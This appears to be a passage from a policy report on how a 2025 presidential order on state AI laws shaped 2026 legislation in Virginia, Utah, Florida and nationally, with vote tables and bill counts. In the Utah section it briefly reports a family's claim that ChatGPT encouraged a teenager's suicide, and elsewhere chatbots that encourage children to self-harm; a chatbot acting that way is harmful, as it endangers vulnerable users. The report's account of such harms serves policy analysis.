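Hayes told Radio IQ in May that he had turned the bill into a study because of Trump's threat to the broadband money. The history of SB 384, the Senate's companion bill, suggests that cost mattered too. The Senate technology committee kept the licensing system in that bill on 28 January, but a week later the Finance and Appropriations Committee proposed the study instead, in a new version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026). When HB 797 reached the Senate, the technology committee used essentially the same text.

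Cost is an obvious reason for a finance committee to prefer a study, and the legislature later budgeted only $25,000 for this one. In its text, the committee asks JCOTS to examine the cost of a verification system and doesn't mention the order or broadband. Hayes's explanation may well be why he accepted the change, but it doesn't establish why the Senate committee proposed it. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

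### The chatbot bills

The order's influence is easier to see in the bills on chatbots. Maldonado's HB 635 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots in Virginia unless the chatbots were incapable of certain actions, such as encouraging children to harm themselves. Hayes was one of its sponsors.

Maldonado, a former technology lawyer, at first thought the bill was probably safe because it protected children, but the order's child-safety exemption covers only the bill for Congress. On 4 February a House subcommittee recommended postponing HB 635, and the full committee did so on 9 February. Maldonado blamed the "chilling effect of the AI executive order on state actions", according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). The following week she pointed out that the White House had warned Utah about a bill that also concerned child safety.

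The Senate was less worried. Durant's SB 796, introduced on 23 January with sponsors from both parties, would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots and required companies to verify users' ages. On 16 February senators rejected their committee's draft in favor of Durant's, and the next day they passed the bill 39 to 1. Bill Stanley, a Republican who voted for it, said "We make our own decisions for our children" and that he was not worried about losing federal money.

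SB 796 then went to Hayes's committee. On 2 March the committee had a new draft but postponed the bill to 2027, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026). It was a voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. Durant later said that children could not "wait another day".

Industry opposition may have contributed to the delay. In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB 635*, the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill's rules were too broad and would harm privacy and limit access to useful tools. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported the bill, citing its own finding that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. Both groups' comments concern the bill's merits, not broadband funding.

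Still, the order is the best explanation for the postponement. The Senate had passed its version almost unanimously, and the chair of the House committee had sponsored a similar bill. Kira Allmann, the JCOTS analyst who later studied both bills, also attributed their failure to the order. In an interview published in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026), she said it had a "dramatic chilling effect" on AI legislation in Virginia.

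### Fear or a convenient excuse?

The order also appears to have stopped SB 586, the health insurance bill. At a hearing on 23 February, Hayes listed it among the bills the committee should postpone because they might affect federal funds. VPM News reported that broadband concerns had also stopped Pekarsky's other AI bill, apparently SB 365. Pekarsky said she understood the concerns but didn't think Virginia could "legislate from a position of fear".

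Salim, who sponsored SB 586, called the concerns "real" when the committee shelved the bill. After the session he told Cardinal News that colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving too slowly. He didn't believe his bills would have cost Virginia any money, and thought the attorney general could have sued if they had.

The second view has some merit. Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology", and blaming Trump is easier than telling a colleague that a bill is badly written. But Hayes gave up one of his own bills and postponed another, so he probably took the threat seriously. A lawsuit would also have been riskier than Salim suggested, because the broadband statute gives courts little room to overturn the federal agency's decisions.

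It is not known why several other bills failed. The subcommittee's record for 4 February lists the votes to table HB 758 and HB 668 but gives no explanation. It is also unclear why the police bill failed. VPM News reported that sponsors of rejected bills mainly cited the order, but sponsors have an interest in blaming something other than their own drafting.

Legislators said much less about the risk of a Justice Department lawsuit against Virginia than about the possible loss of broadband money. They could expect to defend a lawsuit after passing a law, but losing the money would hurt communities that had no part in the dispute.

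### What passed and what waits

Governor Spanberger signed HB 797 on 8 April and also approved its Senate companion. The legislation gave the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) until 1 November to study and report on whether a verification system would work. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification, called the legislation "landmark", which overstates it somewhat because it does not license any organization or require checks of any AI system.

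She also signed the schools legislation. As introduced, Rasoul's bill would have made school boards adopt policies against requiring or encouraging students to use chatbots for assignments, according to Axios' *Virginia lawmakers target teen AI chatbot use* (2026). The final law instead directs education officials to collect information on AI use and develop guidance, and creates a pilot program to help schools adopt AI. Rasoul said this fell far short of what he wanted, and that the goal was "not to encroach on the EO". He may have been too cautious, because rules for public schools mostly govern the state's own use of AI, which the order asks Congress to leave to the states.

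The legislature unanimously ordered a separate study of AI policies at Virginia's colleges and universities. Spanberger vetoed none of the bills in the table, and the ones that would have put the heaviest duties on AI companies never reached her.

HB 635, SB 796, SB 586 and SB 269 carry over to 2027. The chatbot bills may change considerably. In August, JCOTS presented a report on them that favors making chatbots safer for all users over relying on age limits. Allmann explained to Hendrix that checking ages can require companies to collect more data about children, and that chatbots have harmed adults too. The commission was due to vote on the recommendations in October.

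Hayes has promised new rules on chatbots for young people in time for 2027. If Commerce still hasn't published its list by then, his committee will again have to guess which bills could cost the state its broadband money.

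## How Republican-led and Democratic-led states responded

Party control is a poor guide to how states responded to Trump's order. Democrats in Virginia shelved AI bills because of it, while Republicans in Utah and Florida each wrote an ambitious bill that the White House lobbied against. Both bills won every vote they got by wide margins, but failed because leaders of each state's Republican-controlled House kept them from a final vote.

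### Utah's AI Transparency Act

Doug Fiefia, the Republican representative who had objected to the ten-year moratorium in 2025, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), he was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

The Utah Legislature's revised *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) took its thresholds and most of its duties from California's SB 53, including a published plan for managing catastrophic risks and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Its maximum fines matched those in New York's RAISE Act.

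Fiefia's main addition was a second plan, for protecting children. It would have covered any large developer's chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The developer would have had to explain how it assessed and reduced the risk of the chatbot harming a child, and report cases where the chatbot did something that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a person had done it.

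This part of HB 286 covered models of any size. If a large developer has trained one enormous model but runs its popular chatbot on a cheaper one below the threshold, SB 53 requires no transparency report for the cheaper model. HB 286 would have required the company to publish a summary of its child-safety assessment before putting a new version of that model into the chatbot.

HB 286 also closed a gap in SB 53 by requiring companies to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. But a company with $100 million in revenue, well below the $500 million threshold, could have run a companion chatbot for teenagers without any plan. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies covered only catastrophic-risk incidents, so a company that found its chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm would have had 15 days to report it.

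### "An unfixable bill"

A House committee backed HB 286 unanimously on 27 January. White House officials then called Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him to drop the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that the officials proposed no specific changes, and that one said Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy him.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, to oppose HB 286. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence long and states that the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gives no reasons and doesn't mention the executive order, a lawsuit or broadband money.

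Utah's Republicans had to explain the White House's opposition to the state's AI bill themselves. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when KUER asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", as Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*.

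The national security objection to Utah's HB 286 is weak, because the bill placed no duties on the federal government and excluded the government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. Companies could redact anything that would endanger national security, and Utah's AI office could accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also questioned whether security was David Sacks's real motive, since Sacks had pushed to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China.

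Republican leaders in Utah had a better objection, that states should not regulate how companies develop AI. Cabrera reports that they feared companies would move to countries with looser laws. Fiefia answered that his bill only asked companies to explain how they would keep people safe. He was mostly right, but the bill would also have required companies to follow their plans, including any promises about testing and securing models before release.

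The administration probably objected to HB 286 because of its potential effect outside Utah. Sacks had already criticized the California law that the bill resembled. If a state as Republican as Utah had adopted a similar law, the White House would have had more trouble describing such rules as Democratic excesses, and Congress would have faced more pressure to copy them than to override them.

House Majority Leader Casey Snider had the bill "circled", which holds a bill on the calendar without a vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) dates this to a few days after the memo, but KUER reported that the bill had been stuck since early February, when officials were already calling Fiefia. If KUER is right, the calls mattered more than the memo. The House sent the bill back to its rules committee on 3 March, and the session ended three days later.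 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but the bill tracker of the advocacy group Better Utah shows it never left the House.

The failure of HB 286 is stronger evidence of federal influence than anything in Colorado, where legislators already wanted to replace their law. The bill had unanimous committee support until the White House intervened, and the speaker openly cited the administration's concerns. But officials stopped it with phone calls and a one-sentence statement, without using any of the powers in the order. They could have done the same if Trump had never signed it.

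### Republicans who objected

A week after the memo, Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said at a Politico event in Washington that regulation "should be left to the states". He distinguished companies that develop models to compete with China from companies that sell "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and said he would act against the second kind. HB 286 covered both activities, often at the same companies, so his distinction would have supported only half of the bill.

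Conservative commentators were harsher. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026), a Salt Lake City newspaper, accused the White House of breaking a compromise with its own voters, because Sacks had said the administration would not use the order against child-safety rules. The law firm Mintz (2026) also noted that the memo was in tension with the order's exemption for those rules. As in Minnesota, the exemption gave Utah no legal protection. According to Axios, the administration never asked Fiefia to remove the catastrophic-risk rules, which it could have done if it objected to them and not to the child protection plan.

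*Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a conservative defense of Utah's HB 286, argued that the bill created no new agency and left technical design to the companies. ParentsRISE!, a group of parents whose children had died after online harms, told Utah's leaders that "unelected officials in DC" had not earned the authority to kill the bill.

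Fiefia avoided a fight and called the memo the start of a "future partnership". After the session he promised to refine the bill with industry, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. On 23 June he beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Going against the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning, though primary voters choose for many reasons and the result doesn't prove that they wanted his AI bill.

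He can introduce a frontier AI bill in the Utah Senate in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would override the catastrophic-risk half of HB 286 but probably not the child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revisions Representative Lori Trahan released in November would allow state laws that are more protective, which could leave both halves intact.

### The Utah bills that went further

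The White House is not known to have objected to Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. It would have required operators to remind minors regularly that they were talking to a machine and to direct users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Speaker Schultz supported the bill, and Cullimore, who had received the memo about HB 286, sponsored it in the Senate.

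The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February, but the Senate rejected it by 15 votes to 12 on 5 March, according to Better Utah. Democrats hold only six of the Senate's 29 seats, so most of the votes against must have come from Republicans. There is no public evidence that the White House intervened in this case.

Utah enacted HB 276, which had two Republican sponsors. Axios' *What we're watching on the last day of the legislative session* (2026) describes it as a ban on distributing deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) shows that the governor signed it in March. It appears to be the bill that Representative Ariel Defay called the Voyeurism Prevention Act, which the House passed unanimously. Defay said she worked on it with the state's AI office and with industry, including on how to avoid frivolous lawsuits.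 Idaho, another Republican-led state, has a law on chatbots for children.

Utah's bill to regulate the development of advanced models drew federal opposition, while its bill against deepfakes became law. This fits the view that child safety and deepfakes are safer subjects for Republican legislators than frontier models, although Florida fits that view less well.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

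Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, announced an "AI bill of rights" on 4 December 2025, a week before Trump signed the order. He already opposed efforts in Congress to block state AI laws, according to Central Florida Public Media (2025). A few days later he posted that an executive order could not preempt state legislation and that a moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules would be "AI amnesty", Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported.

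The resulting bill, SB 482, would have required minors to get a parent's consent before opening an account with a companion chatbot, and chatbots to remind users that they were not human. Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) also lists provisions on political ads made with AI, the unauthorized use of people's names and faces, and state contracts with AI companies tied to countries such as China. Little in the bill concerned catastrophic risk. Companies would generally have had 45 days to fix a violation before facing fines of up to $50,000, according to Caputo (2026), in *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*.

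The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed the bill in January, arguing that a separate Florida system would increase compliance costs "without delivering clear safety benefits". This argument is somewhat persuasive for the consent rule, because companies would have to work out which users were minors, but much less so for the reminders, which they could show to everyone.

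The Florida Senate passed SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March. Both opponents were Republicans, but one, Erin Grall, had tried to give parents more control over AI tools in schools, so her vote does not show that she supported Trump's position. None of the House version's four committees gave it a hearing, and both bills died when the session ended on 13 March.

DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. The Florida Senate voted 37 to 1 for the new bill on 28 April (*Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*, 2026), but it died in a House subcommittee the next day.

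### Why the Florida House refused

House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, first gave the procedural reason that nobody had filed House bills on the subject before the special session. He then told reporters that AI was "bigger than just one state" and cited Trump's order, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. He said Florida would have to act if Congress failed to.

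Perez had explained his thinking on television nine days earlier, saying that the order contained no "mandate" for states to take the initiative and produce "50 different proposals". But a state doesn't need a mandate from the president to protect consumers. Perez could still reasonably prefer a national rule and use his control of the House calendar to wait for one.

It is less clear that the order changed Perez's mind. Caputo reports that the administration contacted him to discourage the bill, but a source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that he had opposed it before hearing from the White House. He was also feuding with DeSantis, and on the same day he refused to take up the governor's bill on vaccine exemptions. The House would probably have blocked SB 482 without the order, though the order gave Perez a more respectable reason for opposing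 the bill than dislike of the governor.

A White House official told The Daily Signal that the administration supports rules that protect minors and pointed to the order's language on children. Yet officials reportedly lobbied against the Florida bill, which was mainly about children and chatbots. They may have objected to its provisions on political ads or likenesses, but the official did not name any. A Republican legislator who wanted to avoid White House opposition could not have been sure that a chatbot bill would do so.

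DeSantis responded by attacking technology companies. Before the special session he released a video calling AI billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", and afterward he accused House Republicans of siding with a "Big Tech cartel". The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration* (2026) quotes him predicting that these Republicans would have to campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts".

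Florida's position may be changing. Sam Garrison, who succeeded Perez as speaker, opened the new term in November by urging the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026). If Garrison means it, the House could pass in 2027 what it refused to consider in 2026. That would suggest that Perez had been more of an obstacle than the federal threat.

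### Democratic-led states

Democrats owed Trump no party loyalty, but not all of them defied him. Minnesota, whose governor and attorney general are Democrats, came closest to open defiance by enacting its ban on "nudification" tools five months after the order and then defending it in court. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's frontier law, dismissed the threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent" (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

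Other Democrats narrowed their rules, as in Colorado, or waited, as in Virginia, but the order was a major reason only in Virginia. ABC News describes a wider retreat from broad AI bills that began when governors vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry. Several of those governors were Democrats, so a Democratic legislator who writes a narrower bill in 2026 may be responding more to her own governor than to Trump.

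The White House also has different ways to persuade Republican-led and Democratic-led states. In Utah, it could call Republican leaders who needed to stay on good terms with the president. Democratic leaders in Virginia would have had little reason to take such a call, but they worried about losing broadband money. This may explain why Virginia legislators talked about federal funds, while Schultz and Perez talked about the federal government's proper role.

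### Joint letters

Republican state legislators responded to the Utah memo with a joint letter protesting against the administration. They wrote that they were "deeply concerned" about officials who pressed lawmakers "in Utah and other states" to abandon bills on the risks of leading AI laboratories (quoted in Mintz, 2026).

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a larger letter opposing the Great American AI Act's three-year ban on state laws. The letter warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the ban in court. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont, co-chair a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a network of younger legislators. He has said that state lawmakers are working together partly because they share the concern about a patchwork of state laws.

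The 203 lawmakers objected to a bill in Congress, not to Trump's order, and someone could oppose one and accept the other. In their bipartisan letters in 2025 and 2026, the attorneys general likewise asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone, rather than objecting to the order.

In September, Cox and other Republican governors joined Democrats in urging the federal government to put guardrails on AI. Cox wanted whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*. HB 286 would have given Utah both. Trump called such concerns a "HOAX". Cox had said in February that states should regulate AI, which is compatible with his call for federal guardrails if he mainly wants AI regulated, whether by the states or the federal government.

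### What voters want

In Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Fiefia announced HB 286 and claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it. That would have to include most of the state's Republicans. But the figure comes from the bill's sponsor, and poll answers depend heavily on wording. Few people will oppose asking a large company how it keeps children safe if the question doesn't mention any drawbacks or opposing arguments.

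The poll also predates the White House memo, so it can't show how many Republicans would have backed the bill knowing that Trump's officials opposed it. It doesn't measure opinion on preemption either, since a voter could support every duty in HB 286 and still prefer that Congress impose them nationwide. DeSantis claimed that a moratorium was "so unpopular with the public" that Congress would not pass it, but he cited no survey.

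### Is there a partisan split?

If AI regulation divided the parties in the states, the votes should roughly match the number of seats each party holds. They rarely do.

| Bill | Majority party in the legislature | Subject | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 438 | Republican | Companion chatbots | House 68–1, Senate 12–15 | Failed |
| Florida SB 482 | Republican | Chatbots and consumer protection | Senate 35–2 | Died in the House |
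| Florida SB 2-D | Republican | Same | Senate 37–1 | Died in the House |
| Virginia SB 796 | Democratic | Chatbots for minors | Senate 39–1 | Postponed to 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Democratic | Automated decisions | House 57–6 | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Democratic | Frontier developers | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Law |

The only close vote was in the Utah Senate, where the Republican majority split. In Florida, no Democrat voted against either bill. Illinois Republicans voted with Democrats even on frontier models, the subject on which the White House opposed legislation in Utah.

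These votes probably overstate the agreement. Florida's senators knew in April that the House was likely to kill the bill, so they could support child safety without much risk of angering the White House or the industry. Utah's leaders kept HB 286 from a floor vote, which spared their members from having to choose publicly between Fiefia and Trump and left no record of who would have opposed the bill.

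Child safety draws the most support from both parties, partly because harms to children are easy to understand and partly because the order appears to exempt child safety laws. Many Republicans distrust large technology companies and think states should govern themselves, so they have reasons to resist a federal ban on state AI laws. But other Republicans worry about competition with China or would rather wait for a national rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found that, by March, Republican-led states were failing to advance AI bills even though some of their lawmakers wanted guardrails.

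The dispute over laws against algorithmic discrimination is fairly partisan, unlike those in Utah and Florida, where Republicans were on both sides. Democrats wrote Colorado's 2024 law, and a Republican governor vetoed Virginia's similar bill in 2025. Trump attacks such rules as ideological, and conservatives who would regulate chatbots for teenagers often agree with him.

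## Whether the order changed how much states legislate

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. They enacted slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026, mainly because some legislatures that passed such laws in 2025 don't meet in even-numbered years. If Trump's order reduced the number of new laws, the effect was too small to show up in the national counts.

### The counts

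*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a company that tracks state bills for clients, lists 635 AI bills and 99 new laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 145 new laws in 2025. By March 2026, MultiState had already counted 1,561 bills in 45 states, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked over 1,200 bills in 2025. The nearest figure to a full-year total for 2026 is in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), an annual review on a personal website, which cites an NCSL count of 1,539 bills and 280 new laws by late November.

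The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, counts only bills that could affect private companies. Its report *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found 210 such bills in 42 states in 2025. In June 2026, Gluck told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more bills than the year before, but the ABC News article reporting this gives no number.

States had enacted 109 new AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

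| Tracker | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 635 bills, 99 laws | 1,208 bills, 145 laws | 1,561 bills by March |
| NCSL | Not available | Over 1,200 bills | 1,539 bills, 280 laws by late November |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Not available | 210 bills | More bills than in 2025, as of June |
| NYU center | Not available | 121 laws by 1 July, 159 by year's end | 109 laws by 1 July |

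The totals differ mainly because the trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and AI spending. The Future of Privacy Forum leaves out changes to criminal law and most bills on elections and schools. Under a similarly narrow definition, its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only 27 state laws for 2023 through 2025 combined.

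Trackers also have to decide how to count duplicates and old bills. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, which MultiState counts as two bills but only one law. In 23 states, bills from 2025 could carry over into 2026, and a tracker that includes them will show a high total early in the year. This may be why MultiState had 1,561 bills in March, when the NCSL had just over 800, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

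It is therefore safest to compare each tracker only with itself. MultiState's bill count rose by 90 percent in 2025 and by another 29 percent in 2026, with most of the year still to come. The NCSL's rose by up to 28 percent. The figure of 280 laws is harder to compare with 2025. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100 laws in 38 states for 2025, but this looks like a mid-year count, since the NYU center found laws in 46 states by December. Comparing 100 with 280 would suggest that states nearly tripled their output, which no other tracker supports.

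### Twelve fewer laws

Brennen's half-year comparison is the most useful because the same center counted laws up to the same date in both years. It shows 12 fewer laws, a fall of about 10 percent. The number of states with a new AI law fell by about 26 percent, from 39 to 29.

But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and Gluck and colleagues together name nine AI laws that Texas, Nevada and Montana enacted in 2025, and neither report lists every law. If the NYU center counted those nine, the legislative calendar accounts for at least three-quarters of the fall.

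The legislative calendar also explains why some states had no new AI law by July. Of the 21 states without one, ten were still in session and four had held no regular session. That leaves about seven that finished their sessions without enacting an AI law, compared with four states that enacted none in all of 2025. The order may have stopped a few states from enacting AI laws, but not as many as ten.

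If the threat to broadband money had worked nationwide, states with more to lose should have enacted fewer laws. Brennen found that states with a new AI law had received an average of $742.2 million from BEAD, and the others $920.9 million. That looks like deterrence, but California alone accounts for much of the gap. It had not yet enacted an AI law in July and has since done so, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. Moving California to the other group makes the averages $779.6 million for states with a law and $873.7 million for those without. (Brennen's article prints these two figures the wrong way round.)

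Texas, which has the largest BEAD allocation (about $3.3 billion) and held no session, accounts for the rest. Without Texas, the average for states with no new law drops to about $745 million, slightly below the average for states with one. The comparison is rough because it uses whole allocations, while the order threatens only the non-deployment funds. Still, it provides no evidence that the states with the most money at stake were less likely to pass a law.

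The figures also don't show that Republicans deferred to Trump. By July, 14 of the 23 states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers had enacted an AI law, or 61 percent, compared with 69 percent of the states that Democrats fully controlled. The 23 include Texas, Montana and North Dakota, whose legislatures did not meet. Among the other 20, the share was 70 percent.

### From anti-bias acts to chatbots

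Most AI laws put no duties on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts 144 of the laws enacted in 2025:

- 67 restrict deepfakes;
- 28 put duties on private developers or deployers;
- 27 impose no duties, and do things like set up a study group;
- 22 cover only the government's own use of AI.

David Sacks cited 1,200 bills as a sign of "fifty states going in fifty different directions". The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) replied with an earlier MultiState count, in which only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. The correction is fair, but a few strict laws that differ from one another can still be costly to comply with.

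Fourteen states enacted rules on companion chatbots in 2026, compared with two in 2025, according to Brennen. Republicans fully controlled eight of those states and Democrats six. Most of the laws require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age checks. Oregon's law is the first chatbot law to let individuals sue, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the start-up lobby Engine.

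States including Iowa and Washington enacted at least six new laws restricting how health insurers use AI. These laws usually bar insurers from relying solely on software to deny coverage. Connecticut and Nebraska restricted using AI to vary prices. Connecticut also required disclosures about AI-related layoffs, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026). Illinois joined California and New York in regulating frontier models, while Connecticut's only frontier-model measure was whistleblower protection.

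Broad acts against algorithmic discrimination did much worse. Brennen describes their "near total collapse", with Colorado's rewrite as the main example. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, sees employment law moving toward audits and duties to prevent discrimination, but one of its main examples is Colorado's new law, which dropped such a duty. However, New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June.

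This shift began well before December 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, published in July 2025, described a move toward targeted rules based on transparency. In October, Gluck and colleagues reported that no state had enacted a new broad law on high-risk AI that year. Only five such bills had advanced beyond one chamber. Connecticut's Senate had cut its bill to little more than disclosure requirements before passing it, and the bill still failed. Health care and chatbots were already among the most common subjects of enacted state AI laws.

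Brennen thinks the order may have pushed legislators further in this direction, because it appeared to spare child safety and data centers. The chatbot laws fit that theory, since most legislators presented them as protecting children. But rules for insurers and prices also spread, and section 8 exempts neither. The number of data-center laws barely changed, from 27 to 28 in the first half of the year, but their content shifted from tax breaks to rules such as Oklahoma's, which makes large users pay for the electricity costs they cause. Worry about household power bills explains that shift at least as well as the order's exemption does. In health care, new laws in the spring of 2026 covered much the same areas as those of 2025, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

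### Deterred, provoked or unmoved

The order could have deterred legislators, provoked them into passing more laws, or made no difference. Each possibility predicts something different.

| Possible effect | What the counts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer bills and laws, especially in states with the most broadband money, and a retreat from subjects Trump attacks | More bills; slightly fewer laws, mostly because of the calendar; no clear pattern by money or party; a retreat from anti-bias acts that began earlier |
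| Provocation | Faster growth after December 2025, and more laws of the kind Trump attacks | Slower growth in bills; a third frontier law, but a retreat from anti-bias acts |
| No difference | Earlier trends continue | Mostly true nationally, but not in every state |

The third possibility fits the national figures best. AI bills were increasing rapidly long before the order. The NCSL counted 86 aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

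Slower growth in 2026 could be weak evidence that the order deterred legislators, but the number of bills could hardly have kept doubling every year, and four legislatures were not in regular session. By 13 January, legislators in 19 states had filed more than 150 AI bills, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) concluded that month that the order did not appear to have affected new filings. But these early filings are little evidence either way, because Trump had signed the order only weeks earlier and legislators had probably been working on many of the bills since the fall.

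Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the order was more likely to matter when committees voted. It mattered at that stage in Virginia, and White House pressure stopped a Utah bill at a similar stage. A few such cases would barely change a national total of more than 100 laws. Other states may also have passed laws partly out of defiance, which would hide some of the deterrence in the total.

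### Other causes

Vetoes by governors had already led legislators to write narrower bills. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, and Virginia's Glenn Youngkin vetoed an anti-bias bill in March 2025. These vetoes explain the retreat from broad acts better than the order does, because they came first and a governor can block a bill outright.

Industry lobbying also pushed against state AI laws. Gluck and colleagues note that companies and free-market groups fought Colorado-style acts in 2025 as a threat to innovation. Campaign money may have added to the pressure. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with over $100 million to spend. That November, it named the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. An ambitious legislator might fear being targeted this way more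 than a letter from the Commerce Department. But industry support can also help a bill pass. According to Engine, OpenAI endorsed Illinois' frontier law after opposing similar efforts. The endorsement may have made it easier for Republicans to vote for the bill.

The chatbot laws were most likely a response to events in AI itself. Parents had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into seven companies that run chatbots, and 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI firms about child safety, according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). Concern about children is bipartisan, which would explain why so many Republican-led states acted. Before most legislatures had met, MultiState already expected chatbots to be a major subject in 2026.

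None of these causes rules out the order as another cause. A Virginia legislator could worry about broadband money, an industry campaign and a badly drafted bill at the same time, and we can't separate those reasons by counting failed bills.

### What the totals leave out

A count of laws gives weak and strong laws equal weight. Virginia's HB 797, which shrank from a licensing system to a study, still adds one to the total for 2026. So does Colorado's SB 26-189, although it replaced a stricter law. A state could weaken all its AI bills under federal pressure and still pass a record number of them.

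The totals also miss bills that legislators decided not to introduce. If a Nebraska legislator read the order in December and dropped an idea for a bill for fear of losing the state's broadband money, no tracker would record it. The published figures therefore can't show whether this kind of deterrence is widespread or rare.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic survey or interview study of how the order affected legislators. Existing accounts, mostly from reporters and people who worked on particular bills, show that it influenced some legislators. They can't show how common the effect was, because reporters tend to visit states where something has visibly gone wrong. In a good study, researchers would ask legislators in every state which bills they had planned before 11 December 2025, then compare those plans with the bills they introduced and the ones that got out of committee.
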